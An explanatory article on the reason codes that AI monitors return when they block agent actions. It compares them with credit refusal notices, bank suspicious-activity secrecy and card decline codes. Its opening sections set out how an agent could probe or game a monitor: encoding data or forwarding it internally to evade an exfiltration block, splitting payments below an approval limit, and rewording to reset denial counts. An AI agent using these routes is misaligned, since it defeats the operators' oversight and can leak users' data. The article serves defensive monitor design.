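# Machine-readable reason codes from AI monitors, and how they can be gamed

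## What a reason code is, who reads it, and what it can give away

An AI monitor is a program or model that judges a request, an output or an action and returns a decision. Monitors screen requests to chatbots and check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to send mail, move money or change files. Along with a refusal, a monitor can return a reason code, a short label from a fixed list that gives the ground for the refusal. Other software can act on the label without a person reading it. The label also reveals something about how the monitor decides, which the refused party can use to try to get past it. This problem is older than AI. US law requires lenders to explain credit refusals, and attackers have broken encryption using overly specific error messages.

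### One blocked email and its three readers

In an example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent tries to send an email that depends on both untrusted outside text and sensitive user data. This combination would let an outsider plant an instruction that makes the agent mail the data out. FORGE, the monitor the paper describes, blocks the call and returns a short explanation that the action would carry sensitive data outside under the influence of untrusted input. It also returns a suggestion not to email external addresses. This feedback is meant to make the agent stop or change course instead of repeating the call.

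In this example, the agent is the subject, meaning the person, program or AI agent whose request or action the monitor judges. The verdict is the monitor's decision, here "deny". Two other parties can also use the reason, but the text the agent received suits neither very well.

One reader is the enforcement point, the software that carries out the verdict. It sits between the agent and the mail server and chooses what happens next: drop the call, try again later, pass the job to another model, or call in a human. Access-control engineers have long kept this component separate from the one that decides. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (Legg and Dangerville, 2026) defines a "policy decision point", which evaluates the rules, and a "policy enforcement point", which requests decisions and enforces them. The split is useful for agents too. The monitor in *POLAR*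 (2026) looks for a way to undo a tool call before allowing it, and the operator can set the same verdict to trigger a refusal, a request for the user's consent, or just a log entry. To choose among such responses, the enforcement point needs a value its code can branch on, which a prose explanation doesn't provide.

The subject needs something it can act on. The notice is the part of the reason that reaches the subject. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a denial comes back to the agent in the place where the tool's output would have been, with an instruction specific to the rule that fired. The paper works through a money transfer in which an attacker has swapped the recipient. The notice points out that the input does not fit the user's request, names the unsupported recipient where it can, and directs the agent back to the original task. Operators often want the notice to contain less than they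 know. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, in *Authorization API 1.0*, a standard interface between decision points and enforcement points, illustrate this with one denial that carries two reasons. Administrators get "Request failed policy C076E82F" and users get "Insufficient privileges. Contact your administrator". (This is only an example; the standard leaves the format of reasons to whoever implements it.)

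The auditor wants to know, perhaps months later, whether the block was right. For this the operator keeps a reason record, the full structured account of the decision. McLennan Community College's *Content of Audit Records* gives a fairly typical minimum for audit logs in general: the type of event, its time, the component, the source, the outcome and the identities involved. A blocked agent action also raises the question of what actually happened in the world. In *Feedback request* (2026), a thread on the forum of the agent toolkit LangChain, a developer proposed recording a blocked tool call as a completed policy decision, with a field stating that no side effect occurred. Another participant objected that nobody can prove this unless the block came before the call went out. The developer agreed and made "unknown" a separate value. For example, a record reading "no side effect" would be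 false if the mail server had already accepted the message when the block arrived.

Codes also let the auditor count denials by reason. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment agents, one group of 187 denied calls breaks down into 148 with a recipient outside the approved list, 17 with an invalid amount, 13 over a limit and 9 without a required audit code. Such a tally shows which rules blocked calls, but not whether those calls should have been blocked. *POLAR*, which logged 1,745 blocked decisions, warns that its log gives no independent judgement of whether each blocked call was harmful. To measure the false positive rate (the share of acceptable cases that the monitor flags or blocks), someone has to judge cases afresh. The false negative rate (the share of unacceptable cases that the monitor lets through) is even harder to measure, because those cases never enter a log of denials.

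### What software needs from a reason

The reason taxonomy is the fixed list of codes and their definitions. A rationale is a reason written in free text for one case. Lumyn's *Reason Codes Are A Contract*, a developer's account of a gate for AI decisions such as refunds, shows why rationales fail as input to software with this example: "Chargeback risk detected (confidence: 0.87). User flagged for suspicious activity." An alarm that matches this text misses the next case, where the confidence is 0.92. A program that counts cases cannot determine whether "suspicious activity" and "unusual behavior" mean the same thing. The text also doesn't specify whether the chargeback risk, the flag or both caused the block.

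*Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023), the internet standard for error reports between programs, made the same distinction earlier. It gives each report a "type", which software must use to identify the problem, and an optional "detail", which is written for humans and which software should not parse. If a program needs a number from the explanation, such as an account balance, the number gets its own field.

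When a language model writes the rationale, the text may also be plausible without describing what caused the verdict. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts from this weakness, though it deals with the justification an agent gives for its own action. Zhu and Wang wrote 96 test cases in which the action contradicts a hard fact, such as the user's actual request. A gate that accepted any non-empty justification allowed 60 of them. A gate that required a properly structured justification, but did not check its contents, still allowed 55. The full version, which compared each field with the server's own records, allowed none. Because the cases were written to fit the gate's rules, the zero shows that the program follows those rules, but not much about how it would handle real attacks. The 55 is more useful because it shows that structure alone helps very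 little. Reason codes have the same weakness, since a language model can pick the wrong code as easily as it can write the wrong sentence.

A machine-actionable reason needs a stable identifier with a published meaning. Lumyn's example of a bad code is CHARGEBACK_RISK_87_PERCENT, which would require a new code for every percentage; the number belongs in a separate field. The taxonomy also needs a version. Lumyn promises that a code will keep its meaning within a version, and it keeps retired codes in the list with a pointer to their replacement. Without these safeguards, an auditor who compares this year's denials with last year's may be comparing two different rules under one name.

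A specification can also map each reason code to a next step. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension of the authorization interface above, does this for cases where a caller returns with an approval and the monitor still denies the request. If the approval has expired or does not cover the action, the caller should request a new one. If the approval is valid but the approved access is not yet in place, the caller should retry. If current policy forbids the action, or the monitor cannot verify the approval, there is no next step. The OpenID Foundation (2026), the standards body behind this work, gives the example of an agent that attempts a vendor payment above a set threshold. The verdict is still "deny", but the agent learns that a manager could approve the payment, requests approval, and asks for a new decision once it is granted.

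Finally, "judged unsafe" and "no decision reached" need separate values. ACAL has four outcomes: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) and Indeterminate. *Authorization decisions*, documentation from the vendor Axiomatics, shows an Indeterminate caused by a rule that expected exactly one value and received none. Zhu and Wang likewise never count a missing fact as a match; it sends the action to review, while a contradiction leads to denial. In Authorization API 1.0, the decision is only true or false. When a caller sends several questions in one message, a failed evaluation may come back as false, and only an optional reason code distinguishes an outage from a refusal.

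The difference between an outage and a judgement of danger matters to all three readers, even though the action is blocked either way. Retrying makes sense after an outage but not after a judgement of danger. An agent that receives "unsafe" during an outage will start rewriting a harmless request, and the auditor will see a false jump in dangerous requests. This distinction is easy to get wrong. Lumyn correctly returns the verdict ABSTAIN with the code STORAGE_UNAVAILABLE when its database fails, but the sample alarm on the same page counts that code among denials, so, read literally, it would not go off during the outage it is meant to detect.

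### Probing, gaming and honest correction

Probing means sending varied requests to learn from the answers what the monitor allows. Zhu and Wang list this as a threat because an adversary may use detailed repair feedback as an "adaptive oracle", a source it can query repeatedly. They propose rate limits, coarse error messages for the model and separate control over who can read the audit data. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, advises more generally that error messages should contain what a reader needs to correct the problem and nothing an attacker could exploit, and that only named roles should see them. Many of a monitor's reasons can't be given in such a message, because the same fact that helps a reader correct the problem also helps an attacker. One example is the name of a rule, which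 some coding agents see when a reviewer blocks them.

Whether harm follows depends on what the subject does with the fact. In the blocked email example, the agent could remove the sensitive data and send the rest. This is improvement, because what the monitor exists to prevent no longer happens. Or the agent could encode the data so that the monitor no longer recognises it, or send it to an internal address that forwards mail outside. This is gaming, which means changing what the monitor measures without changing what it is meant to detect or predict. Both emails would now pass, so telling improvement from gaming requires checking whether the data still reaches the outsider.

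How easily an agent can game a reason code depends on the check behind it. If a notice discloses that payments above a threshold need approval, an agent can split one payment into two smaller ones and send the same money without a manager seeing it. Disclosing that the recipient is not on the approved list is much safer, provided the agent cannot edit the list. In general, revealing a reason is riskier when the monitor measures a proxy that the agent can manipulate than when it directly measures what the rule is meant to control.

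Agents make many attempts. At the strictest level of *APort Vault*, models made 9,385 denied calls in 4,960 evaluations. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in locked-down environments, trials that hit the block on outgoing network traffic averaged 10.5 denials each, compared with 1.4 for trials that hit denials over system privileges. These counts don't distinguish probing from blind repetition, but the agent accumulates responses either way.

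### How much one answer reveals

If a monitor answers with one of *k* codes or with "allowed", it has *k* + 1 possible answers, so each answer conveys at most log₂(*k* + 1) bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A taxonomy of 15 codes gives at most 4 bits per answer, and one of 31 codes at most 5. A rationale can convey far more, since ten words, each from a vocabulary of 1,024, could carry 100 bits.

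Even four or five bits may do harm. Suppose a monitor runs three independent checks, each on a different setting of the request. Each setting has ten possible values, and exactly one passes. Only one of the 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations gets through.

With a bare denial, the subject learns only that the combination it tried is wrong. It has to try combinations one at a time, which takes 1,000 tries in the worst case.

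Now suppose the monitor runs the checks in a fixed order and names the first one that failed. The subject varies only the setting for check one until the code changes, which takes at most 9 failures. The try that passes check one also tests a value for check two, so moving on takes no extra try. Checks two and three each take at most 9 more failures. The subject therefore needs at most 28 tries, with 27 failures and one success.

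If the monitor lists every failed check, the subject can work on all three settings at once. After each try, it changes the settings that failed and keeps the rest. Each setting can fail at most 9 times, so the subject passes by the tenth try.

| Answer to a failed try | Possible answers | Ceiling per answer | Average information in the first answer | Most tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Denied" only | 2 | 1 bit | 0.011 bits | 1,000 |
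| First failed check | 4 | 2 bits | 0.52 bits | 28 |
| All failed checks | 8 | 3 bits | 1.41 bits | 10 |

(With three checks there are seven possible lists of failures, so *k* is 7 in the last row.) Naming the first failed check only doubles the ceiling but cuts the work by a factor of about 36. The fourth column explains most of the difference. A blind first guess fails 999 times in 1,000, so a bare denial gives almost no information, far less than its one-bit ceiling. Naming a check also splits one large search into three small ones, an effect the ceiling doesn't measure.

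The bound understates the harm in other ways too. It covers only one answer, and the total grows with every try, so a hundred answers at 5 bits each can carry 500 bits. It also counts only the information conveyed by which code the monitor returns. The subject may learn a great deal about the monitor from a code's published definition before making the first request, and others can reuse what one subject learns without making any tries themselves.

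Real systems resemble different rows of the table. Nottingham and colleagues recommend that a service with several different problems report only the most relevant or urgent one, while Lumyn returns every code that applies. *MetaPermit* checks its rules in order, so a notice tied to its fourth rule reveals that the request passed the other three.

The subject's chance of getting through depends heavily on the denial limit, a rule that stops the subject or calls a human after a set number of denials. If the monitor stops the subject at the tenth denial, the chance is 1% with bare denials, 22% when the code names the first failure, and 100% with the full list. If it stops the subject at the third denial, the chances are 0.3%, 1% and 2.7%. Detailed reasons therefore add fairly little risk under a strict limit, as long as the subject cannot start over with a new session or account.

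### Where the comparison with a lock breaks down

These numbers apply to a combination lock, not to a monitor that judges meaning in context. An email has no list of ten settings, and the agent can reword it endlessly. A change that satisfies one check may also trip another, so nobody can compute a worst case like 28.

Some of the differences between a lock and a monitor favour the subject. A wrong value on a lock gives no hint about neighbouring values, but a monitor tends to treat similar wordings alike, so a near miss shows the subject what kind of change to try next. A numerical score in the notice would make this search much easier. A lock has one passing combination, whereas every false negative is another way past the monitor, and the subject needs only one. If the monitor's verdicts vary by chance, the subject need not even change the request. For example, if a monitor wrongly allows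 a certain bad request 2% of the time, independently on each try, the chance that at least one of fifty identical copies gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An agent built on a language model also understands the code, so "sensitive data to an external address" immediately suggests half a dozen other routes to it, while "check two" on a lock only identifies a dial.

Context also helps the monitor. *MetaPermit* can allow a money transfer to one recipient and deny the same tool for another, depending on what the user asked for, so a wording that passed in one session may fail in the next. A monitor that sees the whole session can also treat past denials as evidence of what the agent is trying to do. If the agent has reworded a blocked email forty times, the monitor can deny the latest version on that ground, even if it looks fine on its own.

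## Credit refusals in the United States: reasons that the law requires

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The act bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Its detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers and explains in an official commentary. In a credit refusal, the lender's scoring system is the monitor and the applicant is the subject. The lender notifies the applicant of the refusal in a letter called an adverse action notice.

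### What the notice must contain

Adverse action includes denying an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit, according to Circular 2022-03, a CFPB guidance document printed in the Federal Register (2022). The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. It must then give its reasons in writing or explain how to get them.

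A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule, adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repayment. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

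The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor worked against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant therefore learns which factor counted against them, but not its weight, the threshold or how far they fell short.

The commentary also allows a lender to give "incomplete application" as a reason if it cannot decide without information that the applicant left out. If the lender had enough information to decide and refused, it must give the real reasons. When a lender uses a computer score followed by a human review, its reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score was borderline and the reviewer then refused. If a specific factor, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor.

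A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender relies on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors don't replace the ECOA reasons. If a lender refuses someone because the loan is too large for their income, the factors that lowered their credit score may be accurate but unrelated to the refusal.

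The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments expected the reasons to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain themselves. It also expected applicants to learn where their credit was weak. Its examples, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, were a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt. The committee also expected applicants to be able to correct a lender that had acted on wrong information, and it hoped for more competition between lenders. A record that only regulators see could discourage discrimination, but applicants need a notice to learn from the reasons and correct mistakes, and that notice creates the risk of gaming.

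### How a scorecard produces reason codes

A traditional credit scorecard awards points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a passing mark. In the invented example below, the passing mark is 160 and the applicant has 135 points. The other columns give three possible baselines, with the applicant's shortfall on each factor in brackets.

| Factor | Applicant | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just passed |
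|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 50 | 80 (30) | 68 (18) | 52 (2) |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 70 (45) | 34 (9) | 30 (5) |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 60 (35) | 45 (20) | 40 (15) |
| Recent applications for credit | 15 | 40 (25) | 30 (15) | 26 (11) |
| Time at current address | 20 | 30 (10) | 18 (−2) | 17 (−3) |
| Total | 135 | 280 | 195 | 165 |

To find the codes, the lender subtracts the applicant's points from the baseline for each factor, sorts the shortfalls and prints the codes for the largest ones. Suppose it prints two. Measured against the maximum, the reasons are the age of the oldest account and the share of card limits in use. Against the average of all applicants, they are card use and late payments. Against those who just passed, they are card use and recent applications. The applicant, the score and the refusal are the same each time, but the notice is different.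 (With four codes, all three notices would name the same factors in a different order, but only because this scorecard is so short.)

The commentary allows both averages and any other method that gives substantially similar results, but it doesn't mention the maximum. In this example, a lender would struggle to argue that the maximum gives similar results, because the factor that ranks first with the maximum ranks fourth with one average and third with the other.

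Comparing an applicant's points with the maximum picks out factors on which hardly anyone does well. The average applicant earns only 34 of the 70 points for old accounts, so most refused applicants would get that code, and all they can honestly do about it is wait. Comparing with the average of those who just passed is more useful, because it shows what separated this applicant from someone who got the loan. Closing the two gaps it identifies would add 26 points and bring the total to 161, just enough to pass, but the applicant can't work this out from the notice because it contains no points.

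### What becomes harder with machine learning

The subtraction works because each factor adds its points separately. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose a model refuses anyone with very high card balances or a recent default, and an applicant has both. Correcting only one would still leave the applicant refused, so a method that tests one factor at a time would show no effect from either, even though together they are the whole reason for the refusal.

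If the model refuses only people who have both problems, correcting either one is enough to pass, so the same method gives each factor full responsibility for the refusal. Explanation methods that handle such cases need a rule for dividing responsibility between factors, and different rules can produce different reason codes.

Having many inputs makes this worse. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of auto lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. Someone has to decide how to group these into a few reasons. If forty variables describe how a person runs their bank account, each may have a tiny effect, and a ranking of individual variables could leave out all forty.

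The examiners found that these lenders had never validated whether their method for selecting reasons was accurate. They told the lenders to test it, and the lenders responded with new procedures and validation reports. One possible test is to set the named factors to the baseline, rerun the model, and check whether the score moves more than it does when other factors are set to the baseline. This at least catches codes that have nothing to do with the decision.

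In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. Not understanding the model is no defence. A footnote adds that explanations calculated after the fact only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

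Earlier CFPB guidance, which Consumer Compliance Outlook summarises, was more relaxed. It emphasised that Regulation B is flexible enough for AI, partly because lenders don't have to explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness. This is compatible with the later position, because lenders still have to name the right factor.

### When the lender picks the wrong code

Lenders can also misuse a reason taxonomy. Regulation B comes with sample forms that include a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. Ticking the nearest box is quick, and it can hide a factor that the lender would rather not discuss. The CFPB stated in Circular 2023-03, published in the Federal Register (2024), that a lender breaks the law if it ticks the closest box when none is accurate. The lender must instead change the form or tick "other" and write in the actual reason.

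In the circular's clearest example, an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession. The lender might tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", reasoning that profession is related to future earnings. This would probably be unlawful. It would also mislead the applicant, who might try to raise their income, and hide a factor that a regulator might want to examine for discrimination.

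A code can also be too broad. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, the lender would probably need to give more detail under the circular than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop, its location or the goods bought. Skadden (2024), a law firm, objected that this went beyond the CFPB's sample forms, which contain no reason as specific as a business's location. The objection has some force, since lenders had reasonably treated the forms as a guide to how much detail was expected. But the regulation's instructions already called for more precise wording than the form's in some cases. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", even though the form offers "insufficient credit references".

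In both the profession and the shopping examples, the model uses data the checklist was never designed for. The same can happen to any monitor whose model changes while its codes stay the same. A rising share of "other" is a useful warning that the list is out of date, but only if the people or software choosing the codes select "other" when no specific code fits.

### Which guidance still applies in late 2026

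The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a Federal Register notice (2025). They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB gave general reasons, mainly that it now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. It didn't single out either circular as a misreading of the law, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

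The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, not from the circulars, which mostly applied existing rules to new technology. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. Hosie, Johnson and Yarows (2026), in *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month*, describe the main change as the end of "disparate impact" claims, which rest on a practice's unequal effects rather than on intent. They mention no change to adverse action notices. The amendments took effect on 21 July, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*, and a copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile checked in August still contains the sample forms. Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed’s 2025 Interagency Webinar* reports that the CFPB has said its examinations will look for systemic failures to send the notices. Lenders have mainly lost the agency's worked examples for AI and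 some certainty about how it would apply the rule to them.

In the trade press, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued a replacement, "Circular 2026-03", on 5 May 2026, which holds lenders responsible for giving accurate reasons even when their models are uninterpretable. This circular probably doesn't exist. The description closely matches Circular 2022-03, which also came out in May and has the same final number. In early December 2026, the CFPB's *Recent updates* listed no circulars from 2026, although the number 03 suggests there would have been two earlier ones that year. Hosie and colleagues don't mention the circular in their review of news from May 2026. The CFPB had also withdrawn the same guidance a year earlier, so reissuing it would have been an odd reversal.

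"Circular 2026-03" may exist even though the CFPB's list omits it, because the list also omits the April change to Regulation B, which certainly happened. The CFPB has also been deleting old material. Ncontracts, a compliance software company, reports that the agency began removing thousands of web pages in May. Still, a lender would be unwise to cite the circular without a copy from the CFPB or the Federal Register.

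### How much a refusal helps someone game the score

A credit notice can reveal more than a single reason code. If a form has 24 boxes and the lender ticks between one and four, there are 12,950 possible answers, which can carry at most about 13.7 bits, compared with 4.6 bits for a single code. But applicants can't probe a lender as freely as someone can probe the three-check lock. Each application takes time and usually adds an inquiry to the applicant's credit report, which tends to lower their score, and too many recent inquiries can become a reason for refusal. An AI agent that retries a blocked action faces no such penalty unless the operator creates one.

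*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard theory of gaming a score. In its model, the lender publishes its rule, and each applicant then changes their own features if passing is worth more than the change costs. The lender should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded. The paper gives an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost, but proves that the problem is computationally intractable for arbitrary costs.

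In the scorecard example above, suppose applicants can buy points for $20 each through tricks that don't affect repayment, and each will spend up to $500 to get the loan. The applicant with 135 points can then buy 25 more and reach 160. The lender can respond by raising the passing mark to 185. Only applicants with at least 160 real points can reach the new mark, so the lender approves exactly the people it wanted. But someone with exactly 160 real points now has to spend $500 on tricks to get a loan they already deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) finds that the lender's gains in accuracy come with a greater burden on qualified applicants.

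Two assumptions make the model too pessimistic about real credit. The first is that applicants know the whole rule, whereas a real notice gives them only a few factors. The second is that changing a feature never changes whether the person will repay, so every response counts as gaming.

Some responses to a refusal notice can raise an applicant's score without changing their ability or willingness to repay. The best-known case involves authorized users, who may use someone else's credit card without being responsible for the debt. The card's history can appear on their credit report. Parents add their children this way and spouses add each other, but brokers also began selling places on strangers' old cards with good payment records. Someone whose notice cites the age of their oldest account can use this to gain years of history in a few weeks. *Credit Where None Is Due?* (Brevoort, Avery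 and Canner, 2013), a study of the practice using a national sample of credit records, found that it could raise scores, especially for people with short or thin credit histories.

Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, announced in 2007 that its next version would ignore authorized-user accounts. This would also have hurt people with genuine shared accounts, and Regulation B requires lenders who consider credit history to count accounts that both spouses may use. In 2008 the company decided to keep the accounts in the score and add a method to reduce the benefit from rented ones. It responded to the gaming by measuring the factor better, without hiding that old accounts count. The episode is weak evidence against notices in particular, because the main factors in credit scores were already public and the brokers advertised the trick.

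The usual reply to worries about gaming is that many disclosed reasons can prompt real improvement. Someone who pays their bills on time because a notice cited late payments has become a better borrower, which lenders should want. An experiment with more than 400,000 people with student loans found that borrowers who received messages that they could view their credit score made fewer late payments than those who didn't, and their scores rose (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021, *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*). This supports the reply only indirectly, because the experiment tested access to scores rather than reasons for a refusal.

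Whether a reason leads to improvement also depends on whether the applicant can act on it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that giving applicants a list of factors assumes too much. One assumption is that a change in a factor corresponds to a clear real-world action. An applicant told that their income is too low might take a better-paid job, only to be refused next time for a short period of employment. Another is that factors can be compared using the data alone. In the scorecard above, 15 points for card use and 15 points for account age look equal, but the first may take a month to earn and the second several years. The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same, but the lender may have replaced it by the time the applicant has followed the advice.

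To give more helpful advice, the lender would need to know more about the applicant's life, which Barocas and colleagues see as a drawback in itself because it gives the lender more power. Making the codes vaguer to prevent gaming could hurt honest applicants more than the people it is meant to stop, because a professional broker already knows which trick goes with which code, while an honest applicant often doesn't know what to do.

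### The reports that a bank must keep secret

A bank must explain a refused loan, but it must keep its reports of suspected crimes confidential. A bank that suspects money laundering or certain other crimes, generally in transactions of $5,000 or more, must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. The form combines coded categories of suspicious activity with a written narrative, much like a full reason record. Federal law forbids the bank to tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has filed a report, and Treasury rules extend the ban to any information that would reveal the report's existence.

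A customer who learned of the report could move the money, destroy evidence or switch to another bank. Explaining the reasons for the report would encourage little honest improvement, since a launderer who knew which pattern drew attention would mostly learn to avoid that pattern.

Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to stay below that amount. This splitting, known as structuring, is a federal crime in its own right and one of the coded categories on the form banks use to report suspicious activity. The threshold is public, but customers can't know whether the bank has noticed them avoiding it. An operator of AI agents could similarly publish a payment limit and secretly check for split payments.

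Because of the secrecy rule, a customer whom the bank wrongly suspects can't correct the mistake and may find their account closed without a useful explanation. The bank also loses a source of information about its false positives. A bank that refuses a loan because of suspected fraud must still give the applicant its specific reasons. It can cite the facts behind the refusal, such as income that it couldn't verify, because the secrecy rule covers the report and not the underlying facts.

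A report can be kept secret partly because the payment can still go through while investigators look into it. Someone who is refused a loan or whose email is blocked can see that something went wrong, so only the reason can be withheld.

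## Card declines and encryption errors: codes that had to be made vaguer

A bank also decides on every card payment, but it answers within about two seconds instead of thirty days, and anyone with the card details can try again immediately. Encryption software answers even faster. In both fields, attackers learned to work out secrets by combining information from many refusals, and designers responded by making some of the answers vaguer.

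### How a decline reaches the merchant

When someone pays online, the merchant's website sends the card details to a payment gateway, a company that connects merchants to card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The network passes them to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The issuer replies by the same route with a two-digit response code, such as 51 for insufficient funds or 54 for an expired card. The issuer's approval system is the monitor here, the merchant's checkout software is the enforcement point, and the customer is the subject.

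A merchant mostly needs to know whether to try again. Visa therefore sorts its codes into four categories by next step, which TabaPay's *Visa Response Code Updates* sets out. Mastercard sends a second code, the merchant advice code, alongside the reason. The table matches Visa's categories with the advice codes in IXOPAY's *Understanding Merchant Advice Codes*. (TabaPay and IXOPAY are both payment companies.)

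| Next step | Visa category | Mastercard advice codes |
|---|---|---|
| Never retry | 1: issuer will never approve | 03 (do not try again), 21 (payment cancelled) |
| Retry later | 2: issuer cannot approve now | 02 (try again later), 24 to 30 (wait between one hour and ten days) |
| Correct the data | 3: data quality | 01 (updated information needed) |
| Unclear | 4: generic code | – |

If a decline message gives the reason and the advice separately, the same reason can come with different advice. For example, Mastercard can pair "insufficient funds" with advice to wait an hour, a day or two days, according to TabaPay's *Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC)*.

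Visa allows no retries in category 1 and up to 20 in 30 days in the others. The limit of 20 is probably current, since the processor TabaPay gives it on a page about changes in April 2026, but Nets' *Visa Fines on attempts to complete already declined transactions* still gives 15, the number Visa set in an older notice announcing fees from 2021. PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* lists a fee for each excess retry of $0.10 for domestic payments and $0.25 for cross-border ones. *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026), a notice from the processor Checkout.com, also gives $0.25 for payments between regions, up from $0.15 before 25 April 2026. Adyen, another processor, describes a separate fee for merchants when too many of their payments fail in a month because of incorrect data.

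Mastercard charges for excessive attempts once a card has been declined 10 times in a day, according to Paya's *MasterCard Excessive Authorization Attempts*. The threshold used to be 20. TabaPay's *Excessive Retry Rules* also lists a limit of 35 declines for the same amount in 30 days. Ignoring an advice code costs between $0.03 and €0.50 per payment, depending on the region, according to IXOPAY's *Mastercard Merchant Advice Code Fee*.

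Some merchants' systems got around these limits by changing the amount and trying again. After a decline with advice code 03 or 21, Mastercard used to penalise a retry only if it was for the same amount, according to Evolved's *Mastercard Transaction Processing Excellence Program*. TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards* reports that Mastercard now ignores the amount. Visa's fee has a similar gap, because a merchant whose payment fails with a token, a stand-in for the card number, can retry with the real number and pay nothing. Anyone who sets a denial limit for AI agents also has to decide what counts as the same request. If only exact repeats count, an agent can reset the limit by changing a word.

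Visa and Mastercard also differ on how much the merchant should know. Kalixa's *Visa System Integrity Fees* explains that Visa wants issuers to be specific because merchants who know the reason for a decline send fewer hopeless retries. Visa also charges issuers a fee based on how many generic codes they send. Mastercard has folded several specific codes into three broad ones: 79 for "lifecycle", 82 for "policy" and 83 for "fraud/security". A merchant that receives 83 can't tell a stolen card from an invalid card number.

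The merchant loses little from this merger because the advice code still gives the next step. The broad code can even add information. An invalid card number used to produce a single code but can now produce either 79 or 83, presumably depending on whether the number belongs to a card the bank has replaced or was made up.

### What the customer sees

The customer usually sees something like "Your card was declined", perhaps with a suggestion to use another card or call the bank. The merchant keeps the detailed code for its software and staff.

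Merchants do this because the person at the checkout may be a thief. A message that the card is stolen would warn the thief to stop using it. "Insufficient funds" would suggest that the card details are correct and that a smaller purchase might work. "Wrong security code" would suggest that the other details are right, much as naming the failed check does in the three-check example.

This caution hurts honest customers. A customer who mistyped the expiry date should retype it, one with too little money in the account should use another card, and one whose bank wrongly suspects fraud should call the bank, but all three see the same message. The third may enter the correct details five times, which looks to the bank rather like someone guessing. Others leave without buying. Merchants can't easily count these lost sales, because people who leave rarely explain why.

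A slightly more specific message would recover much of the loss. An honest customer can follow "Check the card number, expiry date and security code" in about ten seconds, because they have the card in their hand. The message helps a guesser much less than naming the wrong field would, although they could still infer that the card isn't blocked and that another guess may be worthwhile. For more sensitive reasons, such as a low balance, the bank can explain the decline in its own app, where the customer has already logged in.

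### When websites check different things

Researchers at Newcastle University and the University of Kent demonstrated a guessing attack that even completely generic messages would not have prevented. Their paper, *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, Arief and colleagues, 2017), studied the payment pages of 389 of the most visited websites. Of these, 26 asked only for the card number and expiry date, 291 also asked for the three-digit security code, and 25 checked part of the address as well. The other 47 used 3D Secure, in which the issuer itself verifies the customer.

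Because the websites checked different details, a plain refusal could be as informative as a specific code. If a website checks only one detail that the guesser doesn't know, "declined" means that this detail is wrong. An expiry date has at most about 60 possible values and a security code has 1,000, so a guesser might need 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 tries if every website checked both. If some websites check the date but not the code, the guesser can find the date there first and then guess the code elsewhere, which reduces the worst case to 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 tries.

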